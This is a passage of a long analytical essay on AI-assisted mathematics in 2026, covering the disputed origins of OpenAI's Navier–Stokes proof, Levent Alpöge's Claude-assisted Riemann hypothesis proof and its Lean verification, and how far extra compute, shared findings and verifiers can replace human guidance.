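It is harder to rule out that OpenAI learned of a promising strategy, because the company admits that a rumour started the effort. That possibility depends on how much the rumour revealed. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it and learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". For Navier–Stokes, that would mean that flows always stay smooth, so the rumour suggested the wrong answer.

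OpenAI may also have received better information. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed on details of their progress. On 3 September, Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the pair had work "in this area" that they were confident in. The email didn't name a problem or mention a force, and OpenAI's run had already been going for two days.

Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing of the pair's work. On the calls, he had learned that the team started with the unforced problem. OpenAI replies that it gave all four versions to different groups, so some would have worked on forcing even without a tip. Its account omits when each group started and how many agents worked on each version. Dated prompts would answer this, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair every prompt it used.

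*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Bubeck said his model solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method. In its written account, OpenAI says only that the proofs "differ significantly". Alpöge, who had just begun to read the Navier–Stokes proof, thought it looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had left out of their release.

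The resemblance seems most likely to come from a shared source, though it could also mean that an unpublished idea had leaked. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing their method since at least 2023, and OpenAI's agents could read online papers in a stored copy. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the Madrid work. A shared source would fit the known facts without requiring any private data, since published papers would explain much of the method, and the rumour and the new model would explain the timing. If so, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the central strategy of OpenAI's model without ever prompting it. Outsiders can't confirm this without the agents' logs.

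Alpöge and Buckmaster continued their work after September. Laín-Sanclemente lists a manuscript by them titled *Finite-time blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations*, dated 20 November. OpenAI's proof had been public for ten weeks by then, so the manuscript can't show whether the two mathematicians would have solved the full problem without that proof.

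## The Riemann hypothesis: what Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Claude. He had previously announced the Jacobian counterexample and worked with Buckmaster on fluids. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper. The code leaves almost no doubt that the proof is correct. Nearly everything known about who contributed what comes from the note, in which Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

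### What the hypothesis states

The Riemann zeta function begins as the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. This sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so it contains information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

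Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and its height grows roughly like x to the power of the zero's real part. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the standard estimate is only about 38,000 too high. If all these zeros have real part 1/2, the error never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A single zero with a larger real part would eventually cause much larger errors.

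Alpöge's proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like ζ(s) whose terms carry repeating weights. They describe the primes in sequences with fixed steps, such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis for these functions the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people often use the name for broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields, in a version that still assumes three published theorems.

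### From a simpler setting to the whole numbers

André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, around 1940. This version limits how many points a curve can have. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for many of these curves.

Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero at every point one wants to count. If its degree is 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 points. But a zero can count more than once, as x = 0 does for x², and the number of times it counts is called its multiplicity. Higher multiplicity lowers the limit, so if every point is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 points. The method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because people normally detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, and a whole number has no obvious derivative.

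Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the main passage of Alpöge's note. Alpöge writes that he had set himself and Claude the task of combining two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", one of them new. He doesn't specify the setting or the ideas there. The setting is almost certainly the finite-field version of the hypothesis, since he mentions elsewhere a new proof of theorems by Weil and Pierre Deligne. One idea seems to be Stepanov's, and the other a new argument from Fourier analysis that depends only on whether certain quantities are positive or negative.

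An early ingredient may have come from an OpenAI model. Alpöge recognised one argument in OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. His timeline starts on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz takes to be a result that OpenAI announced that day. If Mowshowitz is right, Alpöge's contribution here was to see what the result could be used for.

Alpöge then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". This was steering, but it also supplied an idea, since Alpöge was telling the model where to look for a proof. The analogous situation involves automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. A theta lift converts an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Alpöge and Claude tried chaining theta lifts so that each lift would imitate one more unit of multiplicity.

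Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which means a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this length to astonish other mathematicians, though he adds that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else.

A simplified calculation shows why √X is a natural length for the chain. Suppose a chain of m lifts limits the error to about X/m + m. The first term shrinks as multiplicity builds up, and the second grows because longer chains introduce more errors. When X is a trillion, 1,000 lifts limit the error to about a billion. A million lifts, which is √X, limit it to about two million. That is the lowest this formula allows and about the size that the Riemann hypothesis requires. The real inequality is much more complicated, and controlling the errors from such a long chain takes advanced tools from several parts of number theory.

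| Step | Who gets the credit in Alpöge's note | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Problem choice |
| Combining two ideas from the simpler setting | Alpöge | Supplied idea |
| Moving to a matching situation for whole numbers | Alpöge | Steering that contains a supplied idea |
| Trying chains of theta lifts | Both | Shared |
| Making the chain √X long | Claude | The model's own |
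| "Tens" of other surprising steps | Claude | The model's own |
| Formalizing the proof in Lean | Both | Probably almost all the model's own, given its length |

Maier credits Claude with the whole idea of imitating multiplicity by a chain of lifts. Alpöge gives Claude less credit, writing that the ideas from the toy setting "led us" to chains and attributing only the length to Claude. On his account, the proof is a C on the Aletheia scale.

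### Where Claude went ahead

Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is believable because the later steps use automorphic forms on large groups of symmetries, a subject he says he has not mastered well. Once they had obtained multiplicity 2 with a theta lift, he was confident that more lifts would give more multiplicity and that the proof would work, but he could no longer judge each step as an expert would. From then on, he probably guided Claude more with questions and encouragement than with detailed corrections like Bui-Thanh's.

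This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who wrote it within days of the discovery. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge says he is paraphrasing Claude's summary for the parts he knows least. He works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the announcement. He rejects the cynical view of that timing, and a mathematician has little reason to understate his own part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

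Other people may have contributed too. In the note, Alpöge thanks 17 people by name, including the number theorists Manjul Bhargava, Peter Sarnak and Maksym Radziwiłł, but doesn't explain what each did. Alpöge promises proper acknowledgements later.

### What is not public

The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. Alpöge mentions all-nighters, but doesn't say how many hours he spent. He hasn't published his prompts or his conversations with Claude. Nobody seems to have disclosed the exact version of Claude, the number of runs or agents, the compute or the cost. Outsiders therefore can't count his corrections or the approaches he and Claude abandoned.

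The length of the code gives a rough minimum cost. If a line of Lean takes about 15 tokens, 17 million lines come to about 250 million tokens. At the per-token price that put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at $6.5 million, writing them once would cost about $13,000. The true cost was probably many times higher, since this leaves out the reasoning, the failed attempts and a very long prose draft.

### The story of the three-word prompt

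In his note, Alpöge describes weeks of joint work in which he supplied ideas and chose the setting. This contradicts a popular story that a three-word prompt produced the proof. The story may have come from an earlier attempt in August, when an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis.

The August paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner of Anthropic with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which seems to have helped the model overcome its doubts about making any progress. Those doubts can be strong. In a forecast Mowshowitz describes, apparently made shortly before the November announcement, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

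The August attempt produced a significant advance on a related question about the distribution of primes. Anthropic calls it an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the result and worked out how it related to earlier research. Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

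### Checking 17 million lines

Reading Alpöge's code at one line per second without a break would take 197 days. The formalization of the unit distance proof, at 14,831 lines, is more than a thousand times shorter. Nobody tried to read Alpöge's code. Volunteers instead checked what it proves and then ran it through several programs.

The results appeared a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities confirmed four things:

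1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the export.

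The export contains no code that could run and interfere with a checker, which rules out the kind of attack that July's kernel bug allowed. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the check, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed.

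The official comparator run had not finished by the morning of 22 November, and Maier reports that Kevin Buzzard was waiting for it. Four days later, a shorter version of the proof passed comparator's strictest mode, in which six kernels accepted it after five hours.

### Making the proof readable

Before releasing the code, Alpöge and Claude had drafted a written version. It was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Its first theorem began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim did.

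So mathematicians had a proof they knew was correct but couldn't follow. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. The first was a human-readable proof about fluids that Alpöge had written with two other mathematicians and a lot of help from AI.

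Several groups then set out to shorten or explain the proof, nearly all of them with AI models:

| Who | What they produced | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | A Lean proof in 76,000 lines, and a more readable one in 300,000 | A conventional paper |
| Michael Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | A 265-page guide for the zeta function, then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof | Proofs of 13 hypotheses in the guide |
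| Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude | A 73-page account | Some steps that he lists as taken on trust |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | An interactive map linked to the Lean code | A continuous written argument |

Rubinstein's guide shows how much work remained. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory but doesn't prove it, and the only complete proof is still the Lean code.

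Interest was also high outside these groups. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne's talk on the proof. A readable version also helps with claiming the $1 million prize for the problem, which requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

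According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil shared a draft of a rival to Alpöge's proof on 20 November. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked without AI, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. McBurnett writes that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the 940 pages into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo's draft had far more human direction than Alpöge's proof, since a person did all the work, but it had no machine check until other people supplied one.

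### The quasi-Riemann proof of October

OpenAI's October result excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians call this weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). This limit is useless when x is a trillion, because x^(7/8) is then about 32 billion, nearly as large as the count itself. The limit is proportionally much smaller for larger numbers, and when x is 10^80, the possible error is about one ten-billionth of x.

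An internal OpenAI model found this proof outside the company's standard procedure, and OpenAI hasn't said how much people directed it. Alpöge at least says which ideas in his proof were his.

Number theorists worked through the October proof much faster, however. They had already done so when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, 13 days after the proof's release. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It introduces no new concepts and relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered. Both of them studied the proof, and they could recognise much of the argument because of this earlier work.

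Alpöge spent weeks guiding the proof, yet other mathematicians found it harder to read than a proof from a model whose human direction is unknown. Alpöge's proof was far longer, arrived without a paper, and draws on so many branches of number theory that few people, if any, know them all. Human guidance evidently didn't make the result easier to understand. This may be weak evidence about guidance in general, since Alpöge chose to publish before he had learned the whole argument.

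Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. By that measure, the October model had obtained much of the mathematical value, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it did so without a mathematician like Alpöge working with it.

### Whether Claude needed the guidance

Alpöge's note shows that he gave guidance. To find out whether Claude needed it, someone would have to run the same model without him. The August attempt is the closest to such a test, because Sumner gave mostly encouragement. The model didn't prove the hypothesis in that attempt, but it may have been weaker than the one Alpöge used, it may have had less compute, and OpenAI's October results didn't exist yet.

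One detail from August does suggest that guidance mattered. Claude's record of the approaches it had tried includes a "theta tower", another way of arranging theta lifts, with the verdict "no escape". The two constructions may differ in important ways, but Claude had apparently come near the right tools without finding a reason to continue with them. The comparison with Stepanov's method gave Alpöge a reason, because it suggested that each further lift would strengthen the limit.

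OpenAI's efforts give weaker evidence. Its September run on the Millennium problems produced no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but staff had moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A month later its model got as far as 7/8. No model is known to have proved the full hypothesis without a mathematician's ideas, but few such attempts are public.

Alpöge says he was out of his element in the later part of the proof, so he can't have supplied much of the mathematics there. Claude needed little expert guidance for those steps, which make up most of what Alpöge found astonishing. If Claude needed guidance at all, it was early on, in choosing the analogy and the setting.

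Guidance can also make a proof worse. Alpöge suspects that he built strange and inefficient choices into the argument, and he expects much shorter proofs to follow. Without his guidance, a model might have taken a simpler route. Sernau's version has less than 1/200 as many lines, but it rewrites the same development, so we can't tell from it whether another route would have been better.

The choice of problem deserves less credit here than in other cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that one could previously suspect AI models of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for them, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. That is a good point, and forecasters a week earlier had expected a solution around 2035. Some selection remains, because the companies had also tried other Millennium problems that their models didn't solve.

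Anthropic could test whether the model needed Alpöge's early guidance by running the same model many times with only the statement of the hypothesis and no web access. Other runs could add OpenAI's October argument, then the simpler setting, then the suggestion to chain theta lifts. The first hint that led to a proof would show how much of Alpöge's help the model needed at that level of compute. The experiment requires a model whose training ended before 20 November 2026, since later models may have been trained on the proof.

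## What more compute can replace

People trying to settle a conjecture can pay for more test-time compute instead of relying on weeks of guidance from someone like Alpöge. They can let a run last longer, start many separate runs from the same prompt, or have many agents work at once and share findings. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort combined all three, using about 10,000 agents and 130 billion output tokens. Each method can replace a different part of human direction, but only under certain conditions.

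| Use of compute | Human direction it can replace | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Encouragement, and corrections of errors the model can find itself | The model keeps working and notices its mistakes |
| More independent runs | Supplied ideas that the model has only occasionally, and the guess whether to seek a proof or a disproof | Something can pick out the correct run |
| Agents that share findings | Carrying a useful result from one run to another, as Jang and Ryu did by hand | Most of the shared results are right |

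None of these replaces the choice of a problem. That choice matters less with a large budget, because a script can send a model every problem on a list, as Google DeepMind did with 700 Erdős problems.

### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Suppose each run has the same chance p of solving a problem, and no run affects another. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

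1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.02, 35 runs give slightly better than an even chance, and 100 runs give about 87%. A model with this chance on every problem would solve most of a list by repetition alone. Another model might have a chance of 0.04 on half the problems and zero on the rest. Both solve 2% of the list in a single pass, but repetition helps them very differently:

| Runs per problem | p = 0.02 on every problem | p = 0.04 on half, 0 on the rest |
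|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one run, the probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is zero, this equals 1 for every n, so more runs don't help. A benchmark score from one run per problem can't distinguish such a model from one with a small positive p, and even ten runs per problem barely can.

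In practice, it is hard to tell whether p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is zero or just very small. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and an even chance of success takes about 709 runs. The example also shows roughly how much compute a supplied idea can replace. A hint that covers three of the ten steps raises p to 1/128, which reduces the number of runs needed to about 89. A hint for a step that the model gets right once in a thousand tries would reduce the number by a factor of about a thousand.

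The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Runs of one model share the same training and usually the same prompt, so the model may misread the question in the same way each time or keep favouring the same dead end. In an extreme case, 100 runs might contain only ten independent attempts, with the rest duplicating them. With p at 0.02, the chance of at least one success would then be 18% instead of 87%.

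### Measured gains from repetition

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics questions with known answers. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. GPT-5 had 32 runs, and ChatGPT Agent, which could also search the web, had 16. The table gives the share of problems that at least one run solved.

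| Runs per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

If GPT-5 had a 29% chance of solving each problem in a single run, eight runs would have solved about 94% of them, more than twice the measured share. Each doubling of the number of runs also added less than the one before, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. As a check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed. For any one of these problems, 100 new failures make a chance above 3% per run unlikely, but they would also be the usual result if the chance were one in a thousand.

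On this benchmark, changing the model helped less than one might expect, and a new tool helped more than many repeated runs. Epoch AI collected runs of several companies' models, which together solved 165 problems. It sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of those problems were solved by more than one group. The 32 GPT-5 runs added only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it could search the web.

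### Longer runs or fresh starts

A run that has gone on for hours without finding a proof may be close to one, or it may be stuck. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured which is more common. They gave four models 57 olympiad problems and a fixed budget of eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens. The budget could go to one long run or be split among two, four or eight shorter ones.

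If a model always completes a proof in the same block in which it finds the right strategy, and has a chance q of doing so in each block, its total chance over eight blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^8, however the blocks are split into runs. The split matters if the proof takes longer to write. Suppose a run has a 10% chance in each block of finding the strategy, and needs that block and the next to complete the proof. Eight one-block runs can never finish. Four two-block runs succeed only if one of them finds the strategy in its first block, which has a 34% chance. One eight-block run can find it in any of the first seven blocks and still finish, so its chance is 52%.

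Hasan and colleagues separated finding a strategy from completing the proof by supplying the strategy themselves, in a sketch of at most 25 words. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed a proof within one block in 162 of 171 runs, so finding the strategy must have been nearly all of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, which means that longer runs helped it in a way that fresh starts could not. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did better by starting again. With the same total budget, it succeeded in 93 of 171 trials when given four runs, but only 77 when given two longer ones.

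More time also doesn't help if the model stops early. In these tests, a run could end once the model had reviewed its own proof twice in a row without finding a gap. Without the sketch, 38 of Muse's 171 longest runs ended this way with a wrong proof, as did 22 of GPT-5.4's and none of GPT-5.5's. A mathematician could have pointed out the gap, which the unused budget did not help the model find.

Olympiad problems have short proofs, and whoever sets one knows it can be solved. After Deep Think's results levelled off on PhD-level exercises, Feng and colleagues concluded that "inference-time scaling alone would not be sufficient" for research. Further training helped more, and the next version of the model reached the same olympiad scores with about a hundredth of the compute.

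Token use also rises steeply with difficulty. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes 141 subagents that worked on problems from an undergraduate contest, using a proof checker similar to Lean. Five problems used the vast majority of the tokens, while another five used a small fraction. The project used 1.9 billion tokens and cost about $1,760. Only 16 million of those were output tokens, and most of the rest came from the model rereading earlier text, so a token count means little unless we know which tokens it includes. The project was also idle for about 34 of its 52 hours, partly because of usage limits and partly because the user was away. A harness that runs unattended would avoid the delays caused by the user's absence.

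### What exists for open problems

There is much less evidence for open problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Models resolved 147 of them (30%) with a budget of $50 per attempt, and the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 with $200 per attempt. This suggests that a larger budget helps, but the two figures cover different sets of conjectures and may come from different models. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do on famous problems.

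The 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test were much harder. Including its extra attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 completed attempts (about 7%) on 61 of the problems. If its chance had been 7% on every problem, it would have solved about twelve of them at least once. It solved five, and two of those accounted for ten of the 14 successes. This pattern is closer to the case where p = 0 on half the list than to the case where p is the same everywhere.

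The extra attempts also had larger budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. Every successful run on the three problems beyond the original two cost more than the official $300 limit. But because of a pricing mix-up, the original attempts had spent about $550 before they stopped. The model failed to solve Problem 548 in the first attempt but solved it in a later one for $363, so the later success came from either luck or a change in the set-up. Solving Problem 571 cost $617, more than the first attempt had available.

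A better model achieved more than any of these repetitions. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's list of solved problems had grown from five to 17, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Some problems that had seemed out of reach were therefore out of reach only for GPT-6 Astra at that budget.

No one seems to have published a full curve for a set of open problems that keeps the model fixed and increases the number of runs or tokens. Adamczewski and Bloom call for such a study. OpenAI's chart covers only the unit distance problem, which the model had already solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another test on open problems, but the test allows only four runs per problem, each with up to a million output tokens. There is even less data on agents that share findings. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is a single data point, and the company hasn't reported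 what 10,000 agents would have done without exchanging messages.

### The NOVA model and results out of reach

In theory, some results might stay out of reach however many runs one pays for. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models discovery as a loop. An AI model generates candidate results at random, a verifier accepts some of them, and developers retrain the model on the accepted ones before the loop starts again. The model's support is the set of candidates it has a nonzero probability of generating.

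The "exploration barrier" follows from one assumption, that retraining never adds to the support. Each round's support then lies inside the previous round's, so the loop can only find results that were in the support at the start. For a valid result outside the initial support, p is zero in every round.

A person can break the barrier by changing what the model generates. NOVA's theorem on human guidance establishes only that if an expert's guidance keeps every valid result the model could already generate and adds at least one new one, the set of reachable results grows. This nearly restates the theorem's assumption, and whether an expert can provide such guidance is an empirical question. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that a reachable result may still go undiscovered if its probability is tiny or the verifier rejects it.

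The assumption of zero probabilities fits language models poorly, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some chance, so any finite proof has a positive probability. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore say that the relevant set for such models is the "effective support", the results that have a non-negligible chance within the available budget. The barrier then depends on the size of the budget. If a proof has a one in a million chance per run, 100 runs find it with probability 0.01%, but a million runs find it with probability 63%. A hint that raises the chance to one in a hundred gives 100 runs the same 63%. The hint therefore replaces a 10,000-fold increase in runs, but the person who gives it isn't strictly necessary if that much compute is available.

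NOVA also models how the compute needed grows with the number of distinct results found. If results are ranked from most to least likely to be found, and their probabilities fall as a power of rank, then finding D distinct results takes compute roughly proportional to D^α, where α is above 1. The model keeps generating results it already has, so each new one takes more compute than the last. Finding twice as many results takes about 2.3 times as much compute if α = 1.2, and four times as much if α = 2. Nobody has measured α for mathematics, and the paper describes its own values as placeholders.

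### How shared findings change the odds

One reply to NOVA is that a model's chances can change between rounds of training. A model that has just proved a useful lemma, or received one from another agent, will write different things from one that has only the problem statement. Avestimehr and colleagues allow for this by listing composition, or combining earlier results, among the mechanisms that could expand the support.

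Sharing ideas between agents can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a proof. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and a run has a one in a thousand chance of finding each. If the runs are independent, a single run has to find both, which takes a million attempts on average. If the agents can recognise the first idea when one of them finds it and pass it on, they need about 1,000 attempts for the first idea and another 1,000 for the second, or about 2,000 in total.

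Several successful projects worked in roughly this way. Claude reused one of its earlier results on the grid problem, and OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution. In both cases, the model's own earlier work helped in the way a mathematician's idea might have.

The example depends on the agents recognising the first idea. If they can't tell it from 999 wrong ones, they have nothing useful to share, and a convincing false lemma can waste every agent's time. Sharing can also narrow the search. NOVA proves that when retraining repeatedly favours an early success, a valid alternative may never appear. The theorem is about training, but something similar could happen if thousands of agents adopt the first promising approach. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt guarded against this by hiding the favoured approach from most agents.

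The measured benefits so far are modest. Adamczewski found that neither more sophisticated agent loops nor access to 476,000 papers improved results on the integer-sequence conjectures. In First Proof's tests, the best harness solved one or two more problems out of ten than a model alone. The reply does show that NOVA's barrier doesn't prove that people are needed, but no one has measured how much sharing can help a model on an open problem.

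### Why checking limits the number of runs

More runs also produce more wrong proofs. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of producing a correct proof and otherwise produces a wrong one, and an automatic verifier accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. After 100 runs, a mathematician receives about seven proofs, two of them correct. If the chance of a correct proof is zero, the mathematician receives about five, all wrong, and can't tell the two cases apart without reading the proofs.

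Avestimehr and colleagues express the general problem as a ratio. Let M be the share of candidates that are new and valid, U the share that are invalid, r the chance that the verifier accepts a valid one, and δ the chance that it accepts an invalid one. When new results are rare, the number of false results accepted for each new genuine one is about

δU / (rM).

With M at one in a thousand, U and r both at 0.9 and δ at 1%, the verifier accepts ten false results for every genuine one. If the remaining problems are ten times harder, so that M falls to one in ten thousand, it accepts about 100. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of runs, so only a better verifier or a better model can improve it. Aletheia's sweep of the Erdős problems had this difficulty, since most of the answers that passed its verifier were wrong.

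Reading proofs can also cost far more than generating them. Suppose a run costs $50 and an expert's time to check its output costs $1,000. A budget of $21,000 then pays for 20 checked runs. If the price of a run halves, the same budget still pays for only 20. If runs still cost $50 but a computer checks them at almost no cost, the budget pays for about 420.

Lean is important for scaling because δ is essentially zero relative to the formal statement. A script can therefore start hundreds of runs, discard every failure and stop at the first proof that passes, without a person to select among them. In a March 2026 discussion with OpenAI's research chief, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Terence Tao said that the amount of automation one can use before the output becomes "slop" is roughly proportionate to how strict the checking is.

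Because Lean is strict, a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalize it, which lowers p. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance proof as an example. The original paper was 18 pages long, but one complete Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep older theorem that the paper cited. Enough compute to discover a proof may therefore be far too little to formalize it. Formalization should take less compute as people and models add more known theorems to Lean's library.

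People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem, as Bloom did for the Erdős test. More runs would not reveal a mistake in the statement, because they would only make the model more likely to prove the wrong theorem.

Much of mathematics also has no statement for Lean to check. A model gets no credit on the Erdős test for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, though mathematicians might consider that the final result on the conjecture. Tao said that a model might produce a hundred new conjectures or strategies, but only a human expert can give an informed opinion on which are worth pursuing. For this kind of work, additional runs increase the amount that experts have to read.

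## What more mathematicians can add

More runs don't help with a problem that a model has no realistic chance of solving, but a mathematician's idea might. Many mathematicians with different ideas could therefore solve problems that a larger computing budget wouldn't. The stronger resemblance claim is that if many mathematicians each directed many runs of publicly available models, their results would resemble those that AI companies report.

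A thousand mathematicians could each prove a useful lemma this way without any of them settling a famous conjecture. To match the companies, they would have to attempt problems of similar difficulty and settle a similar share of them.

Nobody seems to have published this exact claim, though some remarks come close. After OpenAI's August release, thezvi wrote that the barrier to a result is often "as simple as asking the right question and letting the model cook", and that there had been an "overhang" of proofs within reach of older models. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI says it aims to let researchers "pursue the questions they know best" rather than solve every scientific problem itself. It published that announcement on 29 July, three days before it published ten solutions of its own. Neither source predicts that outsiders would match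 the companies.

### Whether the companies already work this way

The claim that many mathematicians secretly steered the companies' own runs is much stronger than the resemblance claim. It could be false even if the resemblance claim is true, because outsiders might make up for weaker models with better guidance.

Suspicion of undisclosed input from mathematicians dates back at least to First Proof's February round. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists such input among the possible reasons internal systems did so much better than public ones. Google's team said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI's staff did intervene, which The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls "rule-breaking human prompting". OpenAI later said it could handle such problems with a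 simple prompting strategy.

The October release is too large for mathematicians to have closely steered every run. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, and that by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The October results, which seem to come from the same model, appeared 39 days after training began. Spending one day of a mathematician's time on each of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted would have required about 100 mathematicians working every day of that period.

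Steering only the 372 problems with published results would have taken about ten people, which is much easier to imagine, so the size of the release doesn't rule out selective steering. OpenAI says most results each came from one prompt to one agent. That would rule out steering for those results, but outsiders can't check the claim.

### Evidence that outsiders could match the companies

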